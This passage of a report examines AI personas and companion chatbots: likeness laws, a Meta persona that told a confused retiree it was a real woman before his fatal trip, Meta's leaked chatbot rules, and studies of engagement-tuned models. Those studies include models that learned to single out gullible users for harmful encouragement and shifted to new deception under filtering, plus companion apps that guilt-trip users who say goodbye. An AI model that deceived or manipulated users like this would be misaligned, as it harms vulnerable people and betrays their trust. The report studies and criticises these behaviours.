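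The ELVIS Act also covers anyone who offers software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. That probably includes a website that sells cloned voices of country singers, but probably not Meta's AI Studio, because people also used it to make AI characters such as cooking teachers and encouraging dogs.

The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms would also have to monitor for copies, as well as remove them on request, and could be liable for up to $750,000 per work. The committee voted unanimously to send the bill to the full Senate, according to Siler (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously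 Advances NO FAKES Act*.

Platforms would take liability on that scale seriously, but removal on request works better for videos than for chatbots. A video is a single file that its victim can find and report, while a bot writes something new in every private chat, where the celebrity never sees it. Reuters needed several weeks of testing to learn what the Swift bots were telling people. A celebrity can report a bot's public profile, which is enough when the bot is unlicensed. But Cena had no way to hear, and so could not have reported, what a bot was saying in private with his licensed voice. For licensed voices, testing by the company and its licensors matters more than a right to removal.

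Denmark also relies on platforms to remove imitations under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how they handle illegal content. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that a user who reports content must give a substantiated explanation of why it is illegal. A specific ban on unauthorised imitations makes that much easier, because a person could write that the voice imitates hers without her consent, without arguing from privacy or defamation law. The culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, noted in the political agreement behind the bill that regulators can fine a platform that ignores such reports.

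The protection would apply only within Denmark. The earlier draft also covered foreign citizens, so Swift could in principle have had a bot removed there. But the ministry acknowledges in its paper that the same content could remain visible in other countries. The earlier draft provided for damages and court-ordered removal but no criminal penalty, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*.

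Denmark's earlier draft placed the new right to one's own likeness in the Copyright Act. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call this approach fundamentally flawed because copyright is the wrong basis for such a right. Their objection is reasonable, since copyright rewards authors for works they have made and lets them sell the rights. A face is not a work, and few people would want a law that let someone permanently sell the rights to theirs. Still, a person reporting a fake cares less about how the law classifies the right than about whether the platform removes the fake.

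The bill has also moved slowly. When Stampe introduced it on 8 October, she hoped it would take effect at the new year. Lindahl gave 31 March 2026 as the planned starting date, and EPRS gave July. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, records that the Commission sent comments on the draft in February.

### CarynAI, a double that its owner wanted

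Most of these laws depend on whether the person being imitated consented, and Caryn Marjorie consented fully. In May 2023 Marjorie, a 23-year-old influencer with a large following on Snapchat, launched CarynAI, a chatbot version of herself. A start-up called Forever Voices built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. It imitated her voice and personality, acted as a "virtual girlfriend", and cost a dollar a minute. Marjorie promoted it as a cure for loneliness.

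Within days, the chatbot was holding sexually explicit conversations. Marjorie told a reporter that it had "gone rogue" and that she was working around the clock to stop it. She had wanted the double, publicised it and expected to profit from it. But she could not prevent it from saying things in her voice that she objected to, even though she was far closer to the people running it than a film star is to Meta's engineers.

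The right of publicity didn't help Marjorie, because she had allowed the company to use her likeness. She needed control over the persona's instructions, a filter that worked, and a way to pause the service while engineers repaired it. A business that charges by the minute also earns more from conversations that are hard to leave, and a girlfriend persona with few limits is likely to produce many of those. If Marjorie wanted a tamer double, that conflicted with the company's financial interests and her own.

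Another company, BanterAI, later took over CarynAI. Creators can easily overlook the possibility of such a transfer when they sign a licence. An influencer who trusts one start-up may find that a firm she did not choose now holds her voice and her fans' private confessions. A licence for an AI double should require the creator's agreement before anyone can transfer the voice model or the chat records.

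### Jokes without the comedian's face

In October 2026, comedians discovered that Instagram accounts were copying their jokes, a kind of copying that likeness laws hardly cover. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation that identified eight comics whose videos had reappeared with AI-generated women telling the jokes. The profiles were AI-generated, but people may well have run them by hand.

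One, "Aylen Skye", had 250,000 followers. In one video, she told a joke by the American comedian Julia Jasunas word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs". The video advertised a website that led to adult content on Fanvue, a subscription platform. Jasunas reported the video for impersonation. She says Meta replied that it broke no rule, because Skye was passing the joke off as her own and not pretending to be Jasunas.

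Meta's answer was infuriating but correct under its rules. Instagram prohibited impersonation, or posing as a particular person, but its guidelines did not cover copying someone's material, especially if the material had no copyright. It also allowed AI content with a label. Most of Skye's posts were labeled, though the account was not. Viewers could learn from the label that the woman was artificial, but not that Jasunas had written the joke.

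A second account, "Tiffany Sloane", began posting on 11 September and three weeks later had more than 375,000 followers and over seven million views on one stand-up clip, according to Token Runner's *The Joke Thieves* (2026). On 3 October the comedian George Brett Olson posted a side-by-side comparison of the account's video and his own set. The account commented "sorry, won't happen again" and deleted the video and many others. Olson's followers said Meta had also told them that the copy broke no rule. French comedians were copied too. *Des comptes Instagram font réciter à leurs avatars IA érotisés des blagues* (Loupia, 2026) reports that AI avatars recited sketches by Salima Passon, from Marseille, word for word.

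The right of publicity fits this case poorly because the copyists removed the features it protects. Skye's viewers see a different face and have no reason to think of Jasunas. US courts have sometimes extended the right beyond faces. In 1992 an appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a letter board like the one on her show. But that case depended on viewers recognising White, and the joke accounts profited because their viewers did not recognise Jasunas.

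The accounts may have copied comedians' movements as well as their words. The A.V. Club's *Meta finally gets around to introducing new tools* (2026) reports that the accounts' makers use comedians' videos for performance capture, which transfers the movements to the artificial woman. Denmark's bill may come closer to covering this than any of the American laws, because it would also protect artists against digital imitations of their performances, according to B.T. A court would have to decide whether a routine with the same words, timing and gestures but a different body is an imitation of the performance. There is a good case that it is, because timing is much of what a comedian contributes.

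Copyright is the more natural claim, but comedians have rarely succeeded with it. WIRED attributes this partly to stand-up being fleeting and partly to comics having reused many setups and punchlines for years. A word-for-word copy like Skye's should be easier to challenge than a retold joke. Olson's case was harder because the AI version changed the punchline. A lawyer told him that a lawsuit probably wasn't worth the trouble unless Sloane was making millions.

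Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Olson that banning AI content was impractical but that the company should work out how to handle wholesale copying. On 17 November he announced "Content Protection", which alerts eligible creators to visual matches of their videos and lets them track the copy, hide it or add a link to the original (Bennett, 2026, *At last! Instagram cracks down on the AI joke thieves*). Instagram had not yet explained which creators would be eligible.

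Visual matching will catch people who repost a comedian's video, but it is likely to miss the accounts that prompted the complaints, because they had replaced the visuals. Instagram is testing a separate tool to detect reused scripts and jokes, but only with a few creators. Software can easily transcribe a video and compare the words with earlier ones, so it should find Skye's copy, which keeps every "um". Olson's joke with its new punchline will be harder to detect, and a system loose enough to catch it would also flag comedians who had thought of similar jokes independently. Instagram could start by automatically hiding only near-verbatim copies and having people review other possible matches.

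## 2025–2026: "Big sis Billie", Meta's leaked chatbot rules and access for minors

Meta stopped using Kendall Jenner's face for its Billie character in July 2024 but kept a version of the character, "Big sis Billie", on Messenger. It had a picture of another dark-haired woman and the original opening line, which introduced it as the user's "older sister and confidante". Users had made most of the other characters on Meta's apps, but Meta had created this one itself, so it could not blame a user for what Billie told people.

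In March 2025, Billie told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, that it was a real woman, and invited him to its apartment. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the transcript and interviews with Wongbandue's family.

Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but he could no longer concentrate well enough to work in a professional kitchen or cook at home. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Facebook was his main social outlet outside the family, and he often stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand.

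### The conversation and the journey

It is unclear how Wongbandue came across the bot. His first message to it was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and his daughter Julie said every message after that was flirtatious. The whole transcript is only about a thousand words.

He began by calling Billie his sister. He told the bot that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romantic role-play or physical contact. When he wrote that he would not die before they met, the bot said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested that they meet before going any further. The bot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. When he proposed visiting instead, it replied that it was only a 20-minute drive away.

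Wongbandue then asked several times whether Billie was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him an apartment number at 123 Main Street in New York and a door code.

Americans often use 123 Main Street as a sample address, so a healthier man might have noticed that this one looked fake. The model had no home, so it probably made up a plausible-looking answer, as Liv did when Karen Attiah asked who had built it. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie and other Meta personas were still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter and insisting that they were real people. Billie proposed an actual rooftop bar near Penn Station.

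On 25 March, Wongbandue packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York he would not name. Linda feared someone meant to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to dissuade him, took him on an errand to the hardware store, and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8:45 that evening, he set off for the station at a jog.

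He fell near a university parking lot about two miles away and injured his head and neck. He was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse, but he was brain dead, and he died on 28 March after his family agreed to end life support. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

Wongbandue died of a fall on his way to meet someone who did not exist. Billie never encouraged him to hurt himself, and a man in his condition could have fallen while hurrying through the dark on any errand. But the bot gave him a reason for the journey and falsely said it was real when he expressed doubts. Julie believes he would probably have stayed at home if it had not made that claim. That seems likely, because he kept asking, though nobody can be sure how he would have taken an honest answer. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to the fall and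 lists Meta's role as alleged.

### Why the disclosures failed

The conversation did include disclosures. A notice at the top read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen, which Meta could have prevented by pinning it. But the notice also appeared before Wongbandue had any reason to wonder about Billie. By the time he did, he would have had to scroll back to find it. Some state laws now require reminders every few hours, but those might not have helped in a conversation this short.

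The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, which could help only someone who noticed them and knew what they meant. The day after his fall, the family opened his Messenger inbox and found Billie at the top, above his relatives and friends. When Julie told her mother, Linda, a retired nurse, that Billie was an AI, Linda replied, "It's a what?" If Linda did not recognise the term, Meta could hardly expect her husband to understand it as a warning. A label such as "Computer program, not a person" would take up more room but would need no explanation.

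Billie's picture had a blue check mark beside it, like those on Meta's 2023 characters. This made matters worse, because a mark of authenticity suggests to a man wondering whether a woman is real that she is. Meta could remove the confusion by reserving the badge for people and organisations.

Wongbandue asked Billie directly whether she was real, as most people would in his position. A label in small type is unlikely to outweigh a friend's answer, especially one the user hopes to hear. His case is a strong argument for the proposal by Gausen and colleagues that a model must disclose that it is an AI when a user asks. An honest reply would have reached him when he was in doubt, in the chat and in full-size type.

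Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why its bots could tell users they were real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", which was not what the family had complained about.

### The Content Risk Standards

Reuters obtained Meta's rulebook for its chatbots and described it in two articles in August 2025. The "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the bots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carried one of the articles, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The document stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

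Meta's standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors, including romantic role-play, and gave sample replies. They also allowed a bot to praise a child's attractiveness, and one example involved an eight-year-old. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but Meta offered its AI products to users aged 13 and over, so that limit did not cover the teenagers allowed to use them.

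The standards allowed romantic role-play with adults. They also permitted false information, such as an answer recommending healing crystals for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required bots to be accurate. A bot could write a false article about a living public figure if it added a disclaimer. Despite a general ban on hate speech, it could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

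Horwitz found nothing in the document that restricted bots from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet them. The document was detailed on other subjects. Under its rules, a bot could show a boy punching a girl but not one girl impaling another, and it could deflect a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by showing her with an enormous fish. Since Meta anticipated requests this specific, it could also have anticipated a lonely user asking whether Billie was real.

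| Subject | What the standards allowed | Meta's response in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play with minors | Allowed, with sample replies | Removed |
| Romantic role-play with adults | Allowed | Kept |
| False information | Allowed, in some cases only with a disclaimer | Kept |
| Claims to be a real person | No restriction | No comment on why bots could make them |
| Proposals to meet in person | No restriction | No new rule announced |

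Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on sexualised role-play with minors inconsistently. An error is a weak explanation for rules that several departments had approved and that Meta removed only after Reuters asked about them. Meta said it was revising the document but declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not check whether it had fixed the problems.

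Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform letting users post troubling material is different from the platform producing it. The difference is particularly clear with Billie, because Meta supplied the persona, the model and the rules.

### Pressure for less cautious companions

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two people familiar with the meetings said that Mark Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the bots boring. Meta did not comment. The Wall Street Journal had reported similar pressure a few months earlier, but Horwitz wrote that article too, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

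In January 2026, a New Mexico court released internal Meta messages that gave the accounts more support. The state had filed them in a lawsuit over child safety. According to the messages, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers but otherwise favoured fewer restrictions than staff had proposed. One employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls on the chatbots and that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Meta said the state had picked the messages selectively. Most of the messages are other people's summaries of his views, but they were written at the time and not for a lawsuit or a reporter.

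Zuckerberg publicly argued for AI companions on the grounds that most people have fewer friends than they would like. In an April 2025 interview he said that the bots probably would not replace human relationships but could add to people's social lives once the stigma faded. Wongbandue fits his description of people who need more company, since his social life had shrunk after his stroke. But a chatbot could have kept him company without pretending to be human or inviting him anywhere.

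Alison Lee, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Reuters that the best way to keep people using a product is to exploit their desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". She said that putting bots among users' direct messages, which people think of as personal, makes them seem even more human. The Reuters articles do not establish how far Meta trained Billie to hold people's attention, and a rulebook that allows flirting permits such training but does not prove that it took place.

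### User-made characters that posed as therapists

In April 2025, 404 Media reported that "therapist" characters on Instagram, which users had made in AI Studio, claimed to be licensed and made up licence numbers, degrees and practices when asked for proof. In June the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained about such characters to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state officials, naming Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users also make chatbots.

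The person who creates such a character may not intend fraud. They may type a few words about a kind, experienced therapist, and the model makes up a career when a user asks about it, as it did for Diep's neurosurgeon persona. A rule is therefore better aimed at Meta than at the creator, who may never see the conversation in which the false licence appears.

The Content Risk Standards prohibited Meta AI, the company's general assistant, from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend". But a depressed person is probably more likely to follow bad advice from a chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist than from one that says "I recommend". The false claim is also easier to detect. No chatbot holds a therapist's licence, so Meta would not need to judge whether the advice was sound. A filter could block claims to be licensed and tell the user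 that no therapist is present.

The filter would sometimes interrupt a role-play, but without it, someone in distress may put off finding a real therapist because they think they already have one.

### Congress and the regulators

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into Meta on 15 August 2025, the day after the first Reuters article. He asked for every draft of the standards, a list of the products they covered, and the names of the people responsible for them. In September he held a hearing at which parents described their children's conversations with chatbots from other companies. He then introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

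Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, had raised concerns much earlier, in a letter he sent Zuckerberg on 27 September 2023, the day Meta announced its first characters. He refers to it in a later letter to Meta, which his office published. The later letter cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That figure covers every company's bots and includes teenagers who tried one only once, so it does not measure how many relied on Meta's.

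Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, began investigating Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI on 18 August 2025 over whether they had misled people by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, Instagram, Snap and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, and test for harm before and after release.

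The FTC's orders can compel companies to give answers that a newspaper cannot get, including the results of internal tests. But the orders are part of a study and are not accusations that any company broke the law. The FTC's previous study of social media and video companies took almost four years from orders to report. None of the three inquiries appears to have published findings about Meta's bots by December 2026.

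Most of this attention went to children, although the man who died was 76. Children are easier to protect by law because a rule can set an age limit, while few adults would accept a mental fitness test before using Messenger. A ban on bots that claim to be human protects confused adults without anyone having to identify them, and it places little burden on other adults.

### Teenagers' access to the characters

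Meta changed its rules for teenagers several times in the five months after the Reuters articles. In late August 2025 it said it was training its bots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and it temporarily limited teenagers to certain characters, such as those for learning and creativity. On 17 October it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters, block particular ones, and see the topics their children discussed. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the general assistant. Meta planned to introduce the controls on Instagram in early 2026, starting in four English-speaking countries.

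On 23 January 2026, before those controls arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on all its apps worldwide. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's birthday and those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software flagged as likely teenagers. Meta said it was building a new version for teenagers with parental controls. The New Mexico trial was due to begin ten days later, which may have influenced the timing, though Meta presented the pause as a response to parents.

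The pause was a better measure than the parental controls. The controls work only if parents know that the characters exist, find the setting and decide to use it, so they don't protect children with inattentive parents. The pause protects every teenager whose age Meta knows or correctly guesses.

The suspension left Meta AI available to teenagers, even though the Wall Street Journal had found that the assistant would also take part in romantic fantasies with users who said they were under age. Meta has since concentrated on parental supervision of the assistant. ABC News reported in July that the company would warn parents when a teenager's conversations suggest a risk of suicide (*Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). Hutchinson reported in October that parents could see the topics their children asked about but not the conversations (*Meta adds parental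 oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The tools are available worldwide and also let parents restrict use of the app, according to MediaPost (*Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Showing parents only the topics of a chat is a reasonable compromise, because a teenager who expects a parent to read every word may stop asking about sex, drugs or depression. But a list of topics would not reveal the behaviour that caused the scandal. "Relationships" could mean that the child asked how to apologise to a friend or that the bot was flirting. Meta can see which it was, so the company still has to check its bots' replies itself.

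The teen version of the characters does not appear to have returned by early December 2026. Meta's July and October measures concern chats with its AI and the assistant's app, and did not include new characters for teenagers.

How well the pause works depends on how well Meta can identify teenagers. MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026) reported in November that Meta was extending its age-detection system worldwide. If the system classifies a user as between 13 and 17, it moves them to a teen account even if they signed up as an adult. Any such system will miss some teenagers and wrongly restrict some adults. Losing access to a fictional companion is a small inconvenience for an adult, so Meta should accept more wrongful restrictions here than it would for, say, a business account.

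### The New Mexico trial

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, mainly over sexual exploitation and mental health on Facebook and Instagram. The chatbots were a small part of the case. A jury trial on whether Meta had misled young users about the safety of its platforms ended in March 2026. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

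Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial in May, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. He ruled on 6 August that it had. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to its pollution. The ruling allowed him to order changes as well as payments.

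His findings of fact contain only two sentences on chatbots, compared with pages of evidence on notifications, recommendations and teenagers' mental health. The two sentences cite Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified on 7 May about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's bots for sexualised conversations and why this was dangerous for minors. Such brief findings could make the chatbot order easier to attack on appeal.

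Under Biedscheid's order, Meta must stop its chatbots from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with children in New Mexico, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health fund*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Meta must also prevent adults there from using the bots to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child. The decree lasts five years.

Meta can follow the order for children only if it knows which users are children. The order for adults depends only on what a conversation contains, so Meta could use a filter to enforce it for everyone. Both orders apply to any Meta chatbot, including the assistant that teenagers can still use. They also bind Meta for a fixed period, whereas Meta can end its own pause at any time.

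Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the measures apply only in New Mexico and that Meta does not yet have a deadline for introducing them. A law professor told them that Meta could identify New Mexico users reasonably well from their internet addresses. It would be simpler to apply the chatbot rules everywhere, since no other state is likely to object.

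Meta said it would appeal. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to the Albuquerque public radio station KANW (2026). He planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay the $567 million in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported that he was also working with state lawmakers on two bills that would cover AI and chatbots as well as social media. Legislation would be a firmer basis for AI and chatbot rules than the judgment, which was about something else and covered them in only two sentences.

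A much larger agreement that month did even less about chatbots. Meta announced a settlement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The company will pay about $18 billion over ten years, though nearly a third of that depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms. It also agreed to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and a block on the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta's list of protections includes hidden like counts and a ban on extreme makeup filters but does not mention AI characters or chatbots. The time limit and the night-time block also exclude direct messages so that teenagers can keep in touch with friends and family, although Meta had put its AI characters in the same inbox.

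## 2025–2026: Research on AI personas tuned for engagement

Researchers have shown how a persona can come to hold people's attention, and one chatbot company has described doing this to its own users.

Tuning an AI persona for engagement can make it manipulative even if nobody intends that. The operator logs conversations and scores each reply by what the user did next, such as how long they stayed, whether they came back the following day, or whether they pressed a thumbs-up button. The operator then tunes the persona to give more of the kinds of reply that score well.

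### A goodbye scored in minutes

Suppose a user tells a companion persona, "I'm off to bed", and the model drafts two answers. One is "Sleep well, and good luck with the interview tomorrow." The other is "Already? I'll just be sitting here alone, then." In the company's logs, 5% of users keep chatting after warm goodbyes like the first, for an average of four minutes, while 30% keep chatting after guilt-inducing ones like the second, for an average of five.

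If the reward is the expected number of extra minutes, the warm goodbye scores 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the guilt-inducing one scores 0.30 × 5 = 1.5. The guilt-inducing reply scores much higher, although it is untrue and the user needs to sleep.

The company can apply these scores without changing the model, by generating several drafts and sending the one with the highest score. The Zurich researchers' software chose its Reddit comments in a similar way, from 16 candidates. Suppose the model writes a guilt-inducing goodbye one time in twenty, and these goodbyes score highest. The company would then send one 19% of the time if it chose from four drafts, and 56% of the time if it chose from 16.

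Alternatively, the company can train the model on the scores. At first the average reward is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.5, or about 0.27 minutes. The guilt-inducing reply scores far above that average and the warm one slightly below it, so each round of training makes the guilt-inducing reply more likely. Selection is easier to undo because the company can switch it off, while training changes the model itself.

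Whether the guilt-inducing goodbye wins depends on how long the company counts chat time. Suppose this user normally chats for 20 minutes a day. If the guilt trip annoys them into deleting the app, the company loses 600 minutes over the next 30 days. The guilt-inducing goodbye gains only 1.3 minutes, so the company loses time overall if the message drives away more than about one extra user in 460. A company that counts over a month might therefore drop guilt trips for commercial reasons alone. It would not have that reason to drop a trick that keeps people up late without annoying them.

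### Chai's tests on its own users

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made these characters more engaging. The researchers started with GPT-J, a small model by current standards, and trained it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

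The researchers took their labels from a log of 50 million partial conversations instead of paying people to judge the replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it rather than ending the conversation. Another label recorded whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply. A second, smaller model learned to predict these labels. The app then generated four replies each time and sent the one with the best predicted score.

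The company compared this system with the same chatbot without selection, in groups of at least 10,000 new users over 30 days. Selecting replies that were likely to continue the conversation made chats 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. Selecting replies that users were unlikely to reject lengthened chats by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A combined score raised retention the most, by 30.3%. These are relative increases, so a 30.3% rise would take retention from 10 users in 100 to about 13.

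In shorter tests, chats became up to 51% longer with selection alone and up to 54% longer when the company also switched to a different version of GPT-J. The paper's summary lists an increase of up to 70%, but its detailed results include no figure that high.

User ratings worked much less well. Users gave the top mark of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, which left little to learn from. Selecting for four-star replies lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which could be chance. A company that wants longer chats therefore has good reason to track users' behavior and ignore their ratings.

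This is strong evidence that the method works, because it comes from a live product and a randomised comparison. But the researchers assumed that people who chat longer are enjoying themselves, and did not ask users whether they were better off.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Optimizing for approval can be as dangerous as optimizing for length. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

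In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model's answers were almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users and even offering practical advice.

Most real people would not reward such replies, so the researchers made 98% of the simulated users sensible. The other 2% still approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise this 2% from their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

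Harmful behavior toward a small group of users can be invisible in an average. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users, and a company that checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good advice. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died on his way to meet Meta's Billie persona, was confused and welcomed its affection. Such a model might single out a user like him, though nobody has shown that Meta trained Billie the same way.

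The obvious remedies worked only partly. The researchers made ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful therapy replies. It improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a travel-booking setting it changed the kind of deception. After filtering, the chatbot no longer claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, but talked users out of booking instead.

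The experiments do not show how often real companions behave like this. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated users were sometimes unrealistic, and the largest model they tested was still fairly small. But the mechanism requires only that a few users reward harmful replies and that the model can identify them. A companion that stores notes about each user has far more information than the short descriptions in this study provided.

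### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular companion apps already on sale. In each conversation, GPT-4o simulated a customer for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now".

Two people judged whether each reply used emotional appeals to try to keep the user from leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a mental wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. Including Flourish, the overall rate was about 31%.

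The contrast with Flourish suggests that companies can avoid these replies, but the audit does not show why the other apps produced them. Chai had published a method for lengthening conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. On several apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive boyfriend from a romance story may object to a goodbye because someone wrote him that way.

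To measure the effect on real people, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once, and nobody told them beforehand that they would earn a bonus for staying. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

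| Kind of reply | Example | Average time stayed | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" (a plainer version in the quitting experiment) | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
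| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Guilt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's summary reports an increase of up to 14 times, which is only an extra minute and a half, but an app with millions of users could send such a reply every night.

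Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many also answered politely, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself. Chai's assumption that longer chats are more enjoyable does not hold here, because some of the extra messages came from people trying to leave.

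Guilt was a poor commercial tactic because it held people for less than half as long as curiosity and made many more of them want to quit the app. The curiosity reply did not significantly raise the intention to quit, and it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. A company that judges replies by their effect over a month would therefore probably drop the guilt trip in the earlier example and keep the curiosity reply, "one more thing". Complaints about clinging chatbots will not stop manipulation through curiosity, because people hardly notice it.

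A goodbye is easy to detect, so companies could prevent both kinds with a filter that limits the persona's reply to a goodbye. The filter would not cover every conversation, because many end without a recognisable goodbye. In the three sets of chats that De Freitas and colleagues checked, between 11.5% and 23.2% included one, although the share was higher in long conversations.

### Posts that compete for readers

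Many AI-operated accounts also publish posts, which compete for attention. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this competition with two small models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about real news articles. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities picked the post they preferred from each pair, and the researchers trained the model on the winners.

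In the most successful version, the trained Qwen model beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons. The share of its posts with fabricated claims also grew, from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the paper reports as a 188.6% rise in disinformation. One trained model inflated the death toll in a news story. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but a more shocking post can win when readers cannot check it.

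Llama's posts, by contrast, became slightly more popular while the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. This result, which is missing from the paper's summary, weakens the claim that models become less honest as they succeed with an audience. Both models encouraged unsafe behaviour a little more often after training, though still in fewer than 2% of posts.

Another language model simulated the readers, so their preferences may differ from those of people on Instagram. El and Zou tested real people only on sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. The experiment gives companies good reason to check their posts for accuracy after this kind of training, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much misinformation real accounts will produce.

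### Why Meta wants longer conversations

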